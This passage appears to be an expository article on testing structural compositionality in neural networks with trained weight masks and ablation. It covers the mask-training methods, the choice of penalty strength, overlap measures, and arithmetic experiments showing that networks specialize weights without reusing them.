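# Do neural networks split tasks into parts? Subnetwork masks, ablation and circuit probing as tests of structural compositionality

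## What structural compositionality means and how it can be tested

Structural compositionality is a property of some trained neural networks, which compute the separate parts of a task in separate portions of their weights and then combine the results. A network may instead learn the whole task as one pattern, with no portion of its weights devoted to any single part. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced the term in *Break It Down* (2023), a study of networks trained on images and sentences.

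A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer produces the answer. Even a modest image network has millions of weights. Training usually starts from random weights, then runs the network on examples with known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. This procedure makes the answers more accurate but doesn't directly constrain how the weights produce them.

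Suppose a picture contains two shapes, and a rule requires one shape to be inside the other and touching it. The rule combines two yes-or-no questions, whether one shape is inside the other and whether the shapes touch. Each question is a subroutine, and a rule that requires a yes to both is a compositional rule. The two questions allow four kinds of picture, only one of which obeys the rule. Lepori and colleagues turned this into an odd-one-out task in which the network receives three pictures that obey the rule and one that breaks it, and has to identify the one that breaks it. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

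A network could solve this task with two detectors. One set of weights would respond to insideness whether or not the shapes touch, another would respond to contact wherever the shapes lie, and a last stage would require both. Alternatively, the network could store templates of whole pictures that follow the rule and classify each new picture by its resemblance to them. This network would have no part that deals with insideness alone, because it would have learned "inside-and-touching" as a single feature. Real networks may well fall somewhere between these two, so the useful question is usually how compositional a network is.

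### Why right answers do not settle it

The detector network and the template network can give identical answers on ordinary test pictures. The usual way to tell them apart is to hold some combinations out of training, for example by training on blue squares and red circles and then testing on blue circles. Correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization. Pavlick, in the lecture slides *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, calls such tests "neither necessary nor sufficient" for showing that a system works with parts, even though it seems a template network should fail them.

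Correct answers are not necessary for structural compositionality, because a system with perfectly separate parts can still answer wrongly. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian network, a probability model that here has one explicit variable for colour and another for shape. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that its training data contain 19 red objects for every blue one, and that an unclear picture of a blue circle favours blue over red by ten to one. The odds are then 19 to 10 for red, so the model reports a red circle. Colour and shape are still represented separately, but the skewed prior has outweighed the evidence. Errors in perception can also lead to wrong answers. In one of Pavlick's examples, a system has the right rule for matching verbs to subjects but misreads "dog" as plural, and so produces "the dog run".

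The converse failure, in which a system without parts does well on supposedly new combinations, is probably the more common worry. The combinations may have been in the training data, which for large models is too big for anyone to check. Even if a combination was absent, a template system may still handle it. Networks represent their inputs as points in a continuous space, and a blue circle may lie between the blue squares and the red circles, close enough to both for a good guess. As Pavlick puts it, lying in between is not the same as being composed of parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) recalls a precedent from animal psychology. Researchers had used a matching task to test whether animals grasp "same" and "different", until others showed that certain animals solved it by responding to the amount of variety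 in a set of items, without reasoning about relations.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave identically but differ internally. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does. An open-ended evolutionary search had produced a network that draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, by the conventional method, to draw the same skull. The evolved network comes close to having one unbroken function for each aspect of the image, while the trained one splits single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated ones together. No test on the image's pixels could distinguish the two networks. This toy case does not show how often the same thing happens in large networks, but it does show that behaviour alone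 can fail to reveal whether a network splits its task into parts.

### An old dispute about parts

The argument goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. Since people don't understand language this way, Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that the mental representations behind the two sentences "must be made of the same parts". They thought connectionist models gave no reason to expect such parts, but they allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement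 a program. If so, a trained network might have parts that nobody built into it, and researchers can look for them.

For a long time researchers investigated it mainly through behaviour. Lake and Baroni's SCAN benchmark of 2018 asks a network to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, scored almost perfectly on a random split of the data and very poorly when the test called for longer outputs or for new uses of a word learned in isolation. Results like these convinced neither side. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, trace the stalemate partly to the principle of compositionality itself, on which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Until someone specifies the parts, the principle is empty, since a system that treats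 every expression as one big part satisfies it. Hupkes and colleagues therefore replaced the single question with five tests:

- whether a model recombines known parts and rules;
- whether it copes with inputs longer than any in training;
- whether it composes locally or globally;
- whether it tolerates the substitution of synonyms;
- whether it prefers rules or exceptions while learning.

These five questions are clearer, but they all still concern behaviour. Vegner and colleagues object that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, which a benchmark score alone cannot confirm or refute. Failure is also ambiguous, because one component may hold well-structured parts while a later one produces a wrong answer. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a training method by Lake and Baroni that some had taken as an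 answer to the challenge, and found that the resulting model struggles with rules even slightly outside its training data.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) was an early attempt to look for separate concepts inside a network. Lovering and Pavlick made 18 classes of synthetic images, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of stroke, and erased one of these ingredients at a time from the network's internal representation. The other ingredients could still be read from the representation, as they should be if the concepts are separate. But the network's own labels did not change as one would expect if the erased ingredient had been causing them. The erasure method removed only information that a linear classifier can use, so this result may be due as much to the method as to the networks. Either way, the study found parts in the network without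 showing that the network relies on them.

### The two-part test

The test for structural compositionality addresses that gap by acting on the weights. Researchers take the base model, trained on the whole rule, and freeze its weights. They then train a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, using a method that the next section explains. The mask should keep as few weights as possible while the resulting subnetwork still carries out one chosen subroutine, such as insideness. If θ is the weights and m is the mask, the subnetwork has weights θ ⊙ m, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Flipping every zero and one in the mask gives the ablated model, which is the base model without that subnetwork and has weights θ ⊙ (1 − m). Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see what it can no longer do.

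Both halves are then tested on two sets of examples. In the first set, the target test, the odd picture breaks only the rule computed by the subroutine the mask targets. For an insideness mask, that picture shows two shapes that touch, with neither inside the other. In the second set, the odd picture breaks only the other subroutine's rule, so one shape is inside the other but they don't touch. A pure insideness detector should solve the first set and perform at chance on the second, because all four pictures there have one shape inside the other.

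Lepori and colleagues predict that if the network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork should do better on the target test than on the other test, and the ablated model should do worse on the target test than on the other. If the network has entangled the two subroutines, they predict that neither model should show a difference between the tests, because any weights the mask selects serve both subroutines.

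The following accuracies are invented to illustrate the logic. The mask in each case is for insideness.

| Invented network | What remains | Target test (inside) | Other test (contact) | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modular | Subnetwork | 95% | 30% | +65 |
| Modular | Ablated model | 32% | 91% | −59 |
| Entangled | Subnetwork | 90% | 88% | +2 |
| Entangled | Ablated model | 41% | 43% | −2 |

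In the modular network, removing the weights that the mask found reduces accuracy on insideness almost to chance and barely affects accuracy on contact. In the entangled network, it lowers both about equally. The difference between the two accuracies is the main evidence, but their levels also matter. An ablated model that scored 90% on both tests would also show a difference of zero, but probably because the network had a second way of computing insideness and did not need the removed weights.

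Each half of the test makes up for a weakness in the other. Good performance by the subnetwork shows that its weights suffice for insideness, but a search through millions of weights might assemble a working detector that the base model never used. Ablation checks whether the base model depended on those weights. With only one mask, though, insideness might suffer most simply because it is the more fragile skill and any damage would hurt it more. Repeating the procedure with a mask for contact rules this out if ablation then hurts contact more than insideness. Neuroscientists have long applied the same reasoning to brain injuries. They call it a double dissociation when damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the opposite. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this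 as neuroscience's gold standard for modularity.

The researcher has to name the subroutines before running the test, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. A network that divided the task neatly into subroutines no one had thought of could therefore fail.

### Specialization and reuse

Before the inside-and-touching task, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used the same logic of masks and inverted masks to distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Specialization means using different weights for different functions, and reuse means using the same weights wherever the same function is needed. Their example is a network that must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e. If the network specializes, it uses different weights for multiplication and addition. If it reuses weights, it multiplies with the same weights in both expressions, so those weights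 learn from the data for both and can handle a wider range of numbers in each.

Neither specialization nor reuse implies the other, and a network can also combine the results of its subroutines without reusing any of them. Each subroutine has only one job in the inside-and-touching task, so the test can detect specialization but reveals little about reuse. Yet reuse seems the more promising route to compositional generalization, since a part that works only in the setting where the network learned it is little help in a new one. The trained skull network of Kumar and colleagues falls short on specialization because its concepts are tangled, and on reuse because it contains duplicated fragments.

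### Modules by function and modules by wiring

So far a module has meant a set of weights that does a particular job. Another line of research defines modules by their connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which neurons are points and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. An algorithm divides the neurons into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. To score the division, they divide the total weight leading out of each group by the total weight attached to that group's neurons, then add up the fractions. A low sum means the network divides easily into clusters. They then compare the network with copies whose weights they have shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

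This measure needs no data and no guess about subroutines, which is an advantage over masks, but it doesn't show what a cluster does. Filan and colleagues looked for a link to function by training networks on two digits side by side. In one task, the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could benefit from processing each half separately. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than networks trained with the same digit in both halves, but not in absolute terms, so the evidence for a link is suggestive at best.

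More direct evidence suggests that wiring and function are only loosely connected. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two densely wired modules with sparse links between them and gave each module its own digit to recognize. Their measure of structural modularity has a maximum of 0.5, for two modules with no links. Networks that scored above 0.4 still showed only weak specialization, which rose sharply only near the maximum. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports that dividing a network into separate components does not reliably produce specialized functions.

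Two functions can also be separable when they share neurons. Csordás and colleagues chose to mask weights because several computations may share a neuron, each using its own weights. Saha and colleagues tried to assign neurons to two unrelated tasks in one kind of recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, and scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. The index rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the space of neural activity so that each new axis mixed many neurons, and to 0.47 when they used a more flexible linear transformation. A mask over individual weights cannot rotate the space this way. If it fails to separate two subroutines, they may be entangled, or they may be separable along directions that cannot be isolated by keeping some weights and discarding others.

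## How a subnetwork is found by training a mask

Finding the mask for the two-part test resembles ordinary training, except that the weights θ stay frozen and only the mask m changes. Lepori and colleagues look for the mask that minimizes

L(θ ⊙ m) + λ × (number of ones in m)

Here L is the loss, which grows as the subnetwork's answers on the chosen subroutine get worse, and λ is the penalty for each weight kept.

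The examples used to compute L determine how much of the weight removal depends on the penalty. In each example for an insideness mask, three pictures show one shape inside the other, the odd picture doesn't, and contact varies freely. A subnetwork that still responded to contact would often choose the wrong picture, so minimizing the loss removes the weights that respond to contact, and the penalty removes weights that contribute nothing. Csordás and colleagues instead train masks on part of the original task, such as the addition problems from a network that both adds and multiplies. The full network already solves those problems, so the loss alone doesn't favor removing any weights.

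There are usually too many possible masks to try them all. When Lepori and colleagues masked only the last stage of a ResNet-50, a common image network, together with the small network behind it, the mask had 19,398,656 entries. Each entry can be 0 or 1, so there were 2^19,398,656 possible masks, a number with about 5.8 million digits. Testing weights one at a time is feasible in a small network but can mislead. If two weights do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, even though removing both destroys the function. Gradient descent can adjust millions of numbers at once, but it uses how the loss responds to a tiny change in each number, and an entry restricted to 0 or 1 can't change by a tiny amount. Both of the main methods therefore attach an adjustable real number to each weight and derive the mask from it.

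### Random masks with a straight-through gradient

Csordás and colleagues give each weight a number l, its logit, and keep the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^−l). The function σ, called the sigmoid, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at l = 0. Every logit starts near 2.2, which gives a probability of about 0.9. Training then repeatedly samples a mask, runs the subnetwork and adjusts the logits.

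The sampling step has to produce zeros and ones with the right probabilities and still let the loss influence l. Suppose "keep" has the score l and "discard" has the score 0, and add independent random noise to each. The method uses Gumbel noise, which a computer generates as −log(−log U) from a number U drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Applying the sigmoid to the difference between the two noisy scores gives the Gumbel-sigmoid sample

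s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where the temperature τ controls how close s tends to lie to 0 or 1. The mask entry b is 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

A short calculation shows that b equals 1 with probability σ(l). The sample s exceeds 0.5 when the expression inside the sigmoid is positive, which means e^l > log U₁ / log U₂. Since log U₂ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, and exponentiating gives U₁ > U₂^(e^l). For a fixed U₂, this happens with probability 1 − U₂^(e^l). Averaging over U₂ gives 1 − 1/(e^l + 1), which is σ(l). With l = 2.2, e^l is about 9 and the probability is about 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The temperature does not affect this probability, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

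The cut at 0.5 still blocks the gradient, because b doesn't respond to small changes in s. The straight-through estimator gets round this by writing the entry as

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]stop + s

where 1(s > 0.5) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and the gradient calculation treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant. When the network runs, the two copies of s cancel and leave exactly 0 or 1. When the training procedure computes gradients, only the last s counts, so b appears to change one for one with s, and s changes with l at the rate s(1 − s)/τ. This gradient is an approximation and may be biased. Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors at least do not accumulate through the layers, since each path from the loss back to a logit passes through only one such step. They also sample four to eight masks per batch of examples to reduce the noise.

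The penalty is a constant α times the sum of the logits. It pushes every logit down at the same rate, so a weight stays in the subnetwork only if the loss pushes its logit back up. After training, the subnetwork consists of the weights whose probability exceeds 0.5. Most probabilities end up near 0 or 1, so the choice of cut-off rarely matters.

It did matter in one of their language networks, where the vectors that represented words were much larger than the task required. This left many interchangeable sets of weights between the input and the next layer. Each set had only a small probability of being sampled, so the cut-off removed the entire layer. Csordás and colleagues solved the problem by shrinking the word vectors to 16 numbers. The same effect could also remove just a few useful weights, which would be harder to notice than a missing layer.

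Researchers still use these masks. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies Gumbel-sigmoid masks to speech and sound models. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) trains masks over the frozen weights of a navigation system, using a straight-through gradient.

### Masks that harden during training

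Continuous sparsification avoids random sampling. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, introduced it as a way to shrink networks. Each weight again receives a real number, here called s (unrelated to the sample above). An exact mask would be the step function H(s), equal to 1 for positive s and 0 for negative s, but its slope is zero wherever it has one. The method replaces the step with σ(βs), a sigmoid whose steepness depends on β. As β grows, σ(βs) approaches H(s) for every s other than zero. The objective becomes

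L(θ ⊙ σ(βs)) + λ × (sum of all σ(βs))

and gradient descent can minimize it over s at any finite β. Training begins at β = 1, where the mask is a soft dimmer on each weight, and raises β exponentially to a maximum, usually 200. At the end, H(s) replaces the sigmoid and makes every entry exactly 0 or 1.

Two weights with s = 0.05 and s = −0.05 show the hardening. Suppose that training leaves both numbers unchanged:

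| Value of s | Mask at β = 1 | Mask halfway (β ≈ 14) | Mask at β = 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.670 | 0.99995 |
| −0.05 | 0.488 | 0.330 | 0.00005 |

At first the mask scales both weights to about half their size. By the end it leaves one intact and reduces the other almost to zero, although their values of s differ by only 0.1.

The mask entry changes with s at the rate β × σ(βs) × (1 − σ(βs)). For these two weights, the rate is about 0.25 at the start of training, 3.1 halfway through and 0.009 at the end, so most of the sorting happens in the middle and the entries barely move later. Savarese and colleagues warn that a higher final β makes the gradients vanish earlier, so the mask stops training sooner.

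Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and the mask together because they wanted a small network that works well. Lepori and colleagues kept the weights frozen because they wanted to examine the network they already had. They chose continuous sparsification because it had done well in pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. In one comparison on a small image network, it removed 94.4% of the weights while staying within two percentage points of the original accuracy, whereas an earlier method with random masks removed 13.6%. Random masks make a network's output vary from one pass to the next, and the single mask used at the end may behave differently from the sampled ones. But the earlier method did not use the Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through gradient, and its weights could adapt. The comparison is therefore a good reason to try continuous sparsification on a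 frozen network, but only weak evidence that Gumbel-sigmoid masks are worse there.

Both methods end with a binary mask because, as Csordás and colleagues note, a mask with intermediate values could rescale weights arbitrarily and so change the function the network computes. A binary mask can only keep or delete weights, although whether deletion alone can create a new function is also a serious question.

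### How strong the penalty should be

If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that have nothing to do with the subroutine, so two such masks overlap heavily and a modular network looks entangled. A penalty that is too strong removes weights the subroutine needs. Csordás and colleagues set the strength by training a mask on the full task. They raise the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly until accuracy is adequate, for example above 95% of the original. This method has the advantage of not using the separation between subroutines, which is the result of interest, to choose the penalty. In their arithmetic networks, the amount of sharing was not very sensitive to the exact penalty strength.

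In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained masks on a network that edits strings of symbols. They varied λ for two of its operations: "copy", which reproduces a string, and "repeat", which writes it twice. They measured faithfulness as how closely the subnetwork's predicted probabilities match those of the full model, where 1 is a perfect match.

| λ | Copy: faithfulness | Copy: share kept | Repeat: faithfulness | Repeat: share kept |
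|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.228 | 2.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.833 | 10.5% | 0.734 | 13.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.943 | 13.3% | 0.951 | 19.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.992 | 16.2% | 0.982 | 32.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 29.8% | 0.994 | 64.8% |

For "repeat", the last gain in faithfulness, from 0.982 to 0.994, doubles the size of the subnetwork. A researcher could defend a subnetwork with a fifth of the model or one with almost two thirds of it, so the size of an operation's subnetwork depends on the choice of λ.

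Savarese and colleagues found that λ hardly affected how many weights survived, which seems to contradict this, but they varied it only between 0 and 0.00000001, far below the range in the table. In their experiments, the number of surviving weights depended instead on the value at which every s starts, with lower values leaving fewer weights. Lepori and colleagues set λ to 0.00000001 and tried starting values of 0.1, 0.05, 0 and −0.05. With that λ, the entire penalty for a mask with 19.4 million entries is at most about 0.19, while guessing at random among four pictures gives a loss of about 1.39. The starting value therefore probably shaped their masks more than the penalty did.

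The sign of the starting value may affect more than the size of the mask. Starting at 0.05, the mask keeps each weight unless training removes it, so the insideness mask may retain weights irrelevant to insideness, and ablating them later could impair the network's performance on contact. Starting at −0.05, the mask leaves out each weight unless training adds it, so it may miss a duplicate insideness detector, which would then survive the ablation. Either error could make a modular network fail the test.

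### Which layers to mask

Unmasked layers stay intact in both the subnetwork and the ablated model. Lepori and colleagues tried masking all of a ResNet-50, only its third and fourth stages, or only its fourth. Masking only the later stages preserves early processing that both subroutines may need, such as edge detection. It also narrows the conclusion, because the subroutines could separate cleanly in the fourth stage and still share everything before it. The masks also don't cover biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, so even a mask of all zeros would leave some fixed activity.

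In networks trained to add two separate pairs of numbers, Csordás and colleagues found that the result of an ablation depended on how they treated layers it did not target. They deleted the hidden-layer weights that a mask had assigned to one pair. When they also restricted the input and output layers to the weights needed for the full task, accuracy on that pair fell to 7% in a feedforward network, whose signals pass straight from input to output. When they left those two layers unmasked, the networks scored around 90% on both pairs with the same hidden weights deleted. They suspect that the networks contain several subnetworks able to solve the problem, but they could not explain the behaviour.

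### Weights, neurons or activations

A weight mask is the finest-grained of the common choices. If 100 neurons feed 100 others, there are 10,000 weights between them but only 100 neurons in each layer, so a neuron mask has far fewer possibilities to search and the result is easier to inspect. But a neuron mask cannot separate subroutines that share a neuron, which is why Csordás and colleagues masked weights.

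Mondorf and colleagues masked activations, the numbers that neurons output for a particular input. A mask value of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a 0 replaces it with a fixed value, either zero or the neuron's average. The choice of replacement affects which circuit emerges. Weight masks don't involve this choice, because removing a weight always means setting it to zero. Lepori and colleagues used a loss that rewards correct answers, while Mondorf and colleagues used one that rewards agreement with the full model's predictions, so under the second loss a faithful subnetwork should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Circuit probing uses another loss, which scores a mask by how the outputs of one layer group together.

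A mask can also cover edges, the connections through which one component of a network passes its output to another. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* uses DiscoGP, which trains masks over weights and edges together.

### Preparing the base model

Batch normalization, a common part of neural networks, can spoil the test because it rescales activations by averages taken over many examples. The base model's averages don't suit a subnetwork with most of its weights missing, and fresh averages would differ between the target test and the other test. A drop in accuracy might then reflect bad scaling instead of a lost subroutine. Lepori and colleagues replaced batch normalization with instance normalization, which rescales each image separately. This makes the comparison fairer, but their results come from networks built with the test in mind.

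Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Lepori and colleagues avoided it because it makes networks more robust to ablation, presumably by encouraging backups. But when Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that only one class needed from image classifiers, accuracy on that class fell roughly 30–40% further in networks trained with dropout than in those trained without it. This suggests that dropout had made the networks more dependent on class-specific weights. It may create backups in some networks and specialization in others, so researchers have reason to report results with and without it.

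A network too small for its task tends to share weights between subtasks because it has too few to give each subtask its own. Csordás and colleagues found that the amount of sharing between addition and multiplication kept changing with network size, even among networks large enough to solve both. Overlap measured at a single network size is therefore weak evidence about whether training favours modular solutions.

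### Measuring the overlap between masks

Once there are two masks, the usual measure of their similarity is intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that both keep divided by the number that either keeps. Intersection over minimum divides the shared weights by the size of the smaller mask instead. Take a network with ten weights:

| Weights kept by one mask | Weights kept by the other | Shared | IoU | Intersection over minimum |
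|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the larger mask completely contains the smaller one. Intersection over minimum shows this, but an IoU of 0.50 does not, because two masks of the same size that share two thirds of their weights would also have that IoU.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without the sizes of the masks. Two masks that each keep a random 20% of a large network have an expected IoU of about 0.11, and if each keeps 65%, the expected IoU is about 0.48. A weaker penalty produces larger masks, so it can raise the overlap without any change in how the network works. Csordás and colleagues prefer to rely on the loss of accuracy after ablation, and advise drawing conclusions from overlap only when it differs greatly from some reference value.

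Overlap is more useful for checking whether the procedure produces the same mask when repeated. Csordás and colleagues trained ten image networks without dropout on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, they chose ten random pairs of classes and trained two masks per pair with different random seeds. The mean overlap (IoU) over the 100 comparisons was 93.26%, with a standard deviation of 0.96 percentage points. They used pairs of classes to make the masks as sparse as possible, expecting this to be a harder test of stability.

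A lower IoU wouldn't necessarily mean that the method had failed. If a network contains two complete insideness detectors, one run may keep the first and another the second, giving an IoU of zero between two masks that both work. *Double-Scoring* (2026), a study of masks on frozen networks, reports signs that many different masks produce comparable behaviour. Perfect agreement doesn't show that only one subnetwork works, either. Mondorf and colleagues obtained an IoU of 1.0 across five seeds for one string operation, but continuous sparsification starts every run from the same values and uses no random sampling, so it could keep finding the same one of several equally good subnetworks.

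Lepori and colleagues found both stable and unstable masks in a single ResNet-50 trained on a rule about insideness and the number of shapes. Across three runs, the IoU of the insideness masks was between 0.96 and 0.99 in every layer, while that of the number masks ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. The IoU between insideness and number masks ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 and was lower in each layer than both within-subroutine figures, which supports the idea of separate subnetworks. However, the between-subroutine comparison used only weights kept in all three runs. Because the number masks disagreed so much, this excluded many of their weights and probably lowered their overlap with the insideness masks.

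### Software and the cost of searching

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) presents a free Python library that implements these techniques. It works with Hugging Face Transformers models, including the image networks ResNet and ViT and the language models BERT and GPT-2. The user freezes a model and trains a mask over its weights or neurons, using either continuous sparsification or hard-concrete masking, a random method related to the Gumbel-sigmoid. A visualizer shows where one or two subnetworks lie in the model. In the library's example, a two-layer network with a language-model architecture learned addition and multiplication. The subnetworks for the two tasks overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's feedforward block but very little in the second's.

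The library also includes magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, as a baseline. This method depends only on the weights, so at a given size it produces the same mask for insideness as for contact. A trained mask that separates the subroutines no better than this baseline would be poor evidence of modularity.

A single mask takes little compute to train, but many must be trained to choose the settings. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings, combining two learning rates, four starting values and three choices of layers. They repeated this for each of three base models in each of 34 combinations of architecture and subroutine. At about one hour per mask on a single graphics processor (GPU), the search took 2,448 GPU-hours, or 102 days on one GPU. The main results took roughly 300 more GPU-hours.

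Lepori and colleagues chose among the 24 settings by first requiring the subnetwork to reach 90% accuracy on its own training task. Of the settings that passed, they kept the one whose ablated model showed the largest gap in the predicted direction, with good performance on the other subroutine and bad performance on the target. They measured this gap on validation examples, separate from the final test, so the choice could not exploit quirks of the test pictures. The choice still favours the hypothesis, because the reported masks are the most modular-looking of up to 24 attempts. This is reasonable for finding out whether a network can be split cleanly at all, but less suitable for estimating how modular a typical network is. The rule of Csordás and colleagues, which tunes the mask on the full task, has an advantage for that estimate.

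Searching for subnetworks by masking activations also took a lot of compute. Mondorf and colleagues spent about 12 GPU-hours training their base models and about 4,700 on masks, including failed runs and debugging.

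## Arithmetic networks that separate functions but do not reuse them

Csordás and colleagues carried out the first systematic study that used trained masks to link parts of a network to particular functions. They asked whether ordinary training produces specialization, reuse or both. They began with arithmetic, where an experimenter can easily control how a function connects to its inputs and outputs. When two different operations share input and output units, the wiring favors shared weights, so any separation must result from the difference between the operations. If one operation appears twice on separate units, the wiring favors two copies, so any reuse must result from the functions being identical.

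### Two operations through the same inputs and outputs

In the first task, the network adds or multiplies two two-digit numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Each digit has ten input units, one for each possible value, so the two numbers take up 40 units. Two more units indicate the operation, and 20 output units give the two digits of the answer. One base model was a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 units each. The other was an LSTM, a common recurrent network, which received the same input three times before answering. Once a network did the task almost perfectly, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask for addition and another for multiplication.

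In both networks, the two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so even if it contained the whole addition mask, their IoU would be only 1/3.8, or about 0.26.

Each addition or multiplication subnetwork scored 100% on its own operation and at most 3% on the other. When the input called for the other operation, the feedforward network's subnetworks usually still performed their own. The LSTM's subnetworks tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that the LSTM had intertwined the two operations more.

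The feedforward errors may have a simple cause. All the examples used to train the addition mask specify addition, so the mask can discard the connections that switch between operations. A subnetwork without that switch would fail at multiplication even if the two operations shared most of their other weights. The ablated models are therefore a better test of separation:

| Base model | Weights removed | Addition | Multiplication |
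|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feedforward | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | Those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Those for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Only the first row looks like the result for a modular network. Every other removal ruined both operations, so the results are far from a double dissociation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that training is somewhat biased towards specialization but that the separation is limited. They suspect that some of the shared weights near the inputs and outputs help select the operation.

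### One operation through separate inputs and outputs

The second task asks for two sums, a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each pair has its own 40 input units and 20 output units. The operation is the same and the numbers come from the same distribution, so one adder in the hidden layers could handle both pairs. Only the first and last layers would need separate weights.

A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at once, because the signals would mix. Csordás and colleagues therefore presented one pair of numbers at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. An LSTM can do the sums one after the other. In one version it received both pairs for six steps, and in another it received each pair alone for three steps.

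The masks for the two pairs shared few hidden weights, and removing one pair's weights did little harm to the other pair:

| Base model | Weights removed | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feedforward | Those for the first pair | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for the second pair | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for the first pair | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for the second pair | 99% | 2% |
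| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for the first pair | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for the second pair | 99% | 3% |

The high scores in this table are evidence that the two sums do not share an adder. If both had depended on one adder, removing it along with the first pair's weights would have ruined the second sum too. The low scores add little evidence, because removing a pair's input and output weights disconnects that pair whatever the hidden layers do.

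The stricter ablation described in the previous section deleted only hidden weights and restricted the input and output layers to what the full task needed. When it deleted the first pair's hidden weights, the feedforward network scored only 62% on the second pair, compared with 94% in the table. The inverted hidden masks were presumably the same in both versions, so the 94% probably depended partly on spare pathways that the stricter version closed. After the same ablation, the LSTM that received both pairs together still scored 97% on the second pair, against 16% on the first. The evidence against reuse is therefore clearer for the LSTM than for the feedforward network.

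Csordás and colleagues also checked that their method could detect reuse. They took a trained feedforward network and copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so that the hidden layers received both pairs in the same format. The masks they then found for the two pairs shared almost all their hidden weights. The original masks therefore differed because the network processed the pairs differently, and the same hidden layers could handle both pairs if the format matched.

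Across the two tasks, the location of the inputs and outputs affected sharing more than the similarity of the operations did.

### Scrambled digits

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested reuse across 11 tasks. Each task used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the pixels of every image rearranged in the task's own fixed way. They trained a feedforward network on one task after another, this time learning the weights and the mask together. After each task, they froze the weights that the mask had kept, gave the unused ones new random values and started a new mask. They never froze the first layer and instead reset it for every task.

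This design makes complete reuse of the later layers possible. Suppose the first layer has learned weights W for images x, and the next task rearranges the pixels by a permutation P. A new first layer with weights WP⁻¹ would cancel the permutation, because WP⁻¹(Px) = Wx, and every later layer could stay the same. But tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones while enough free weights remained. Sharing increased only when a layer ran out of free weights, which happened first in the small output layer.

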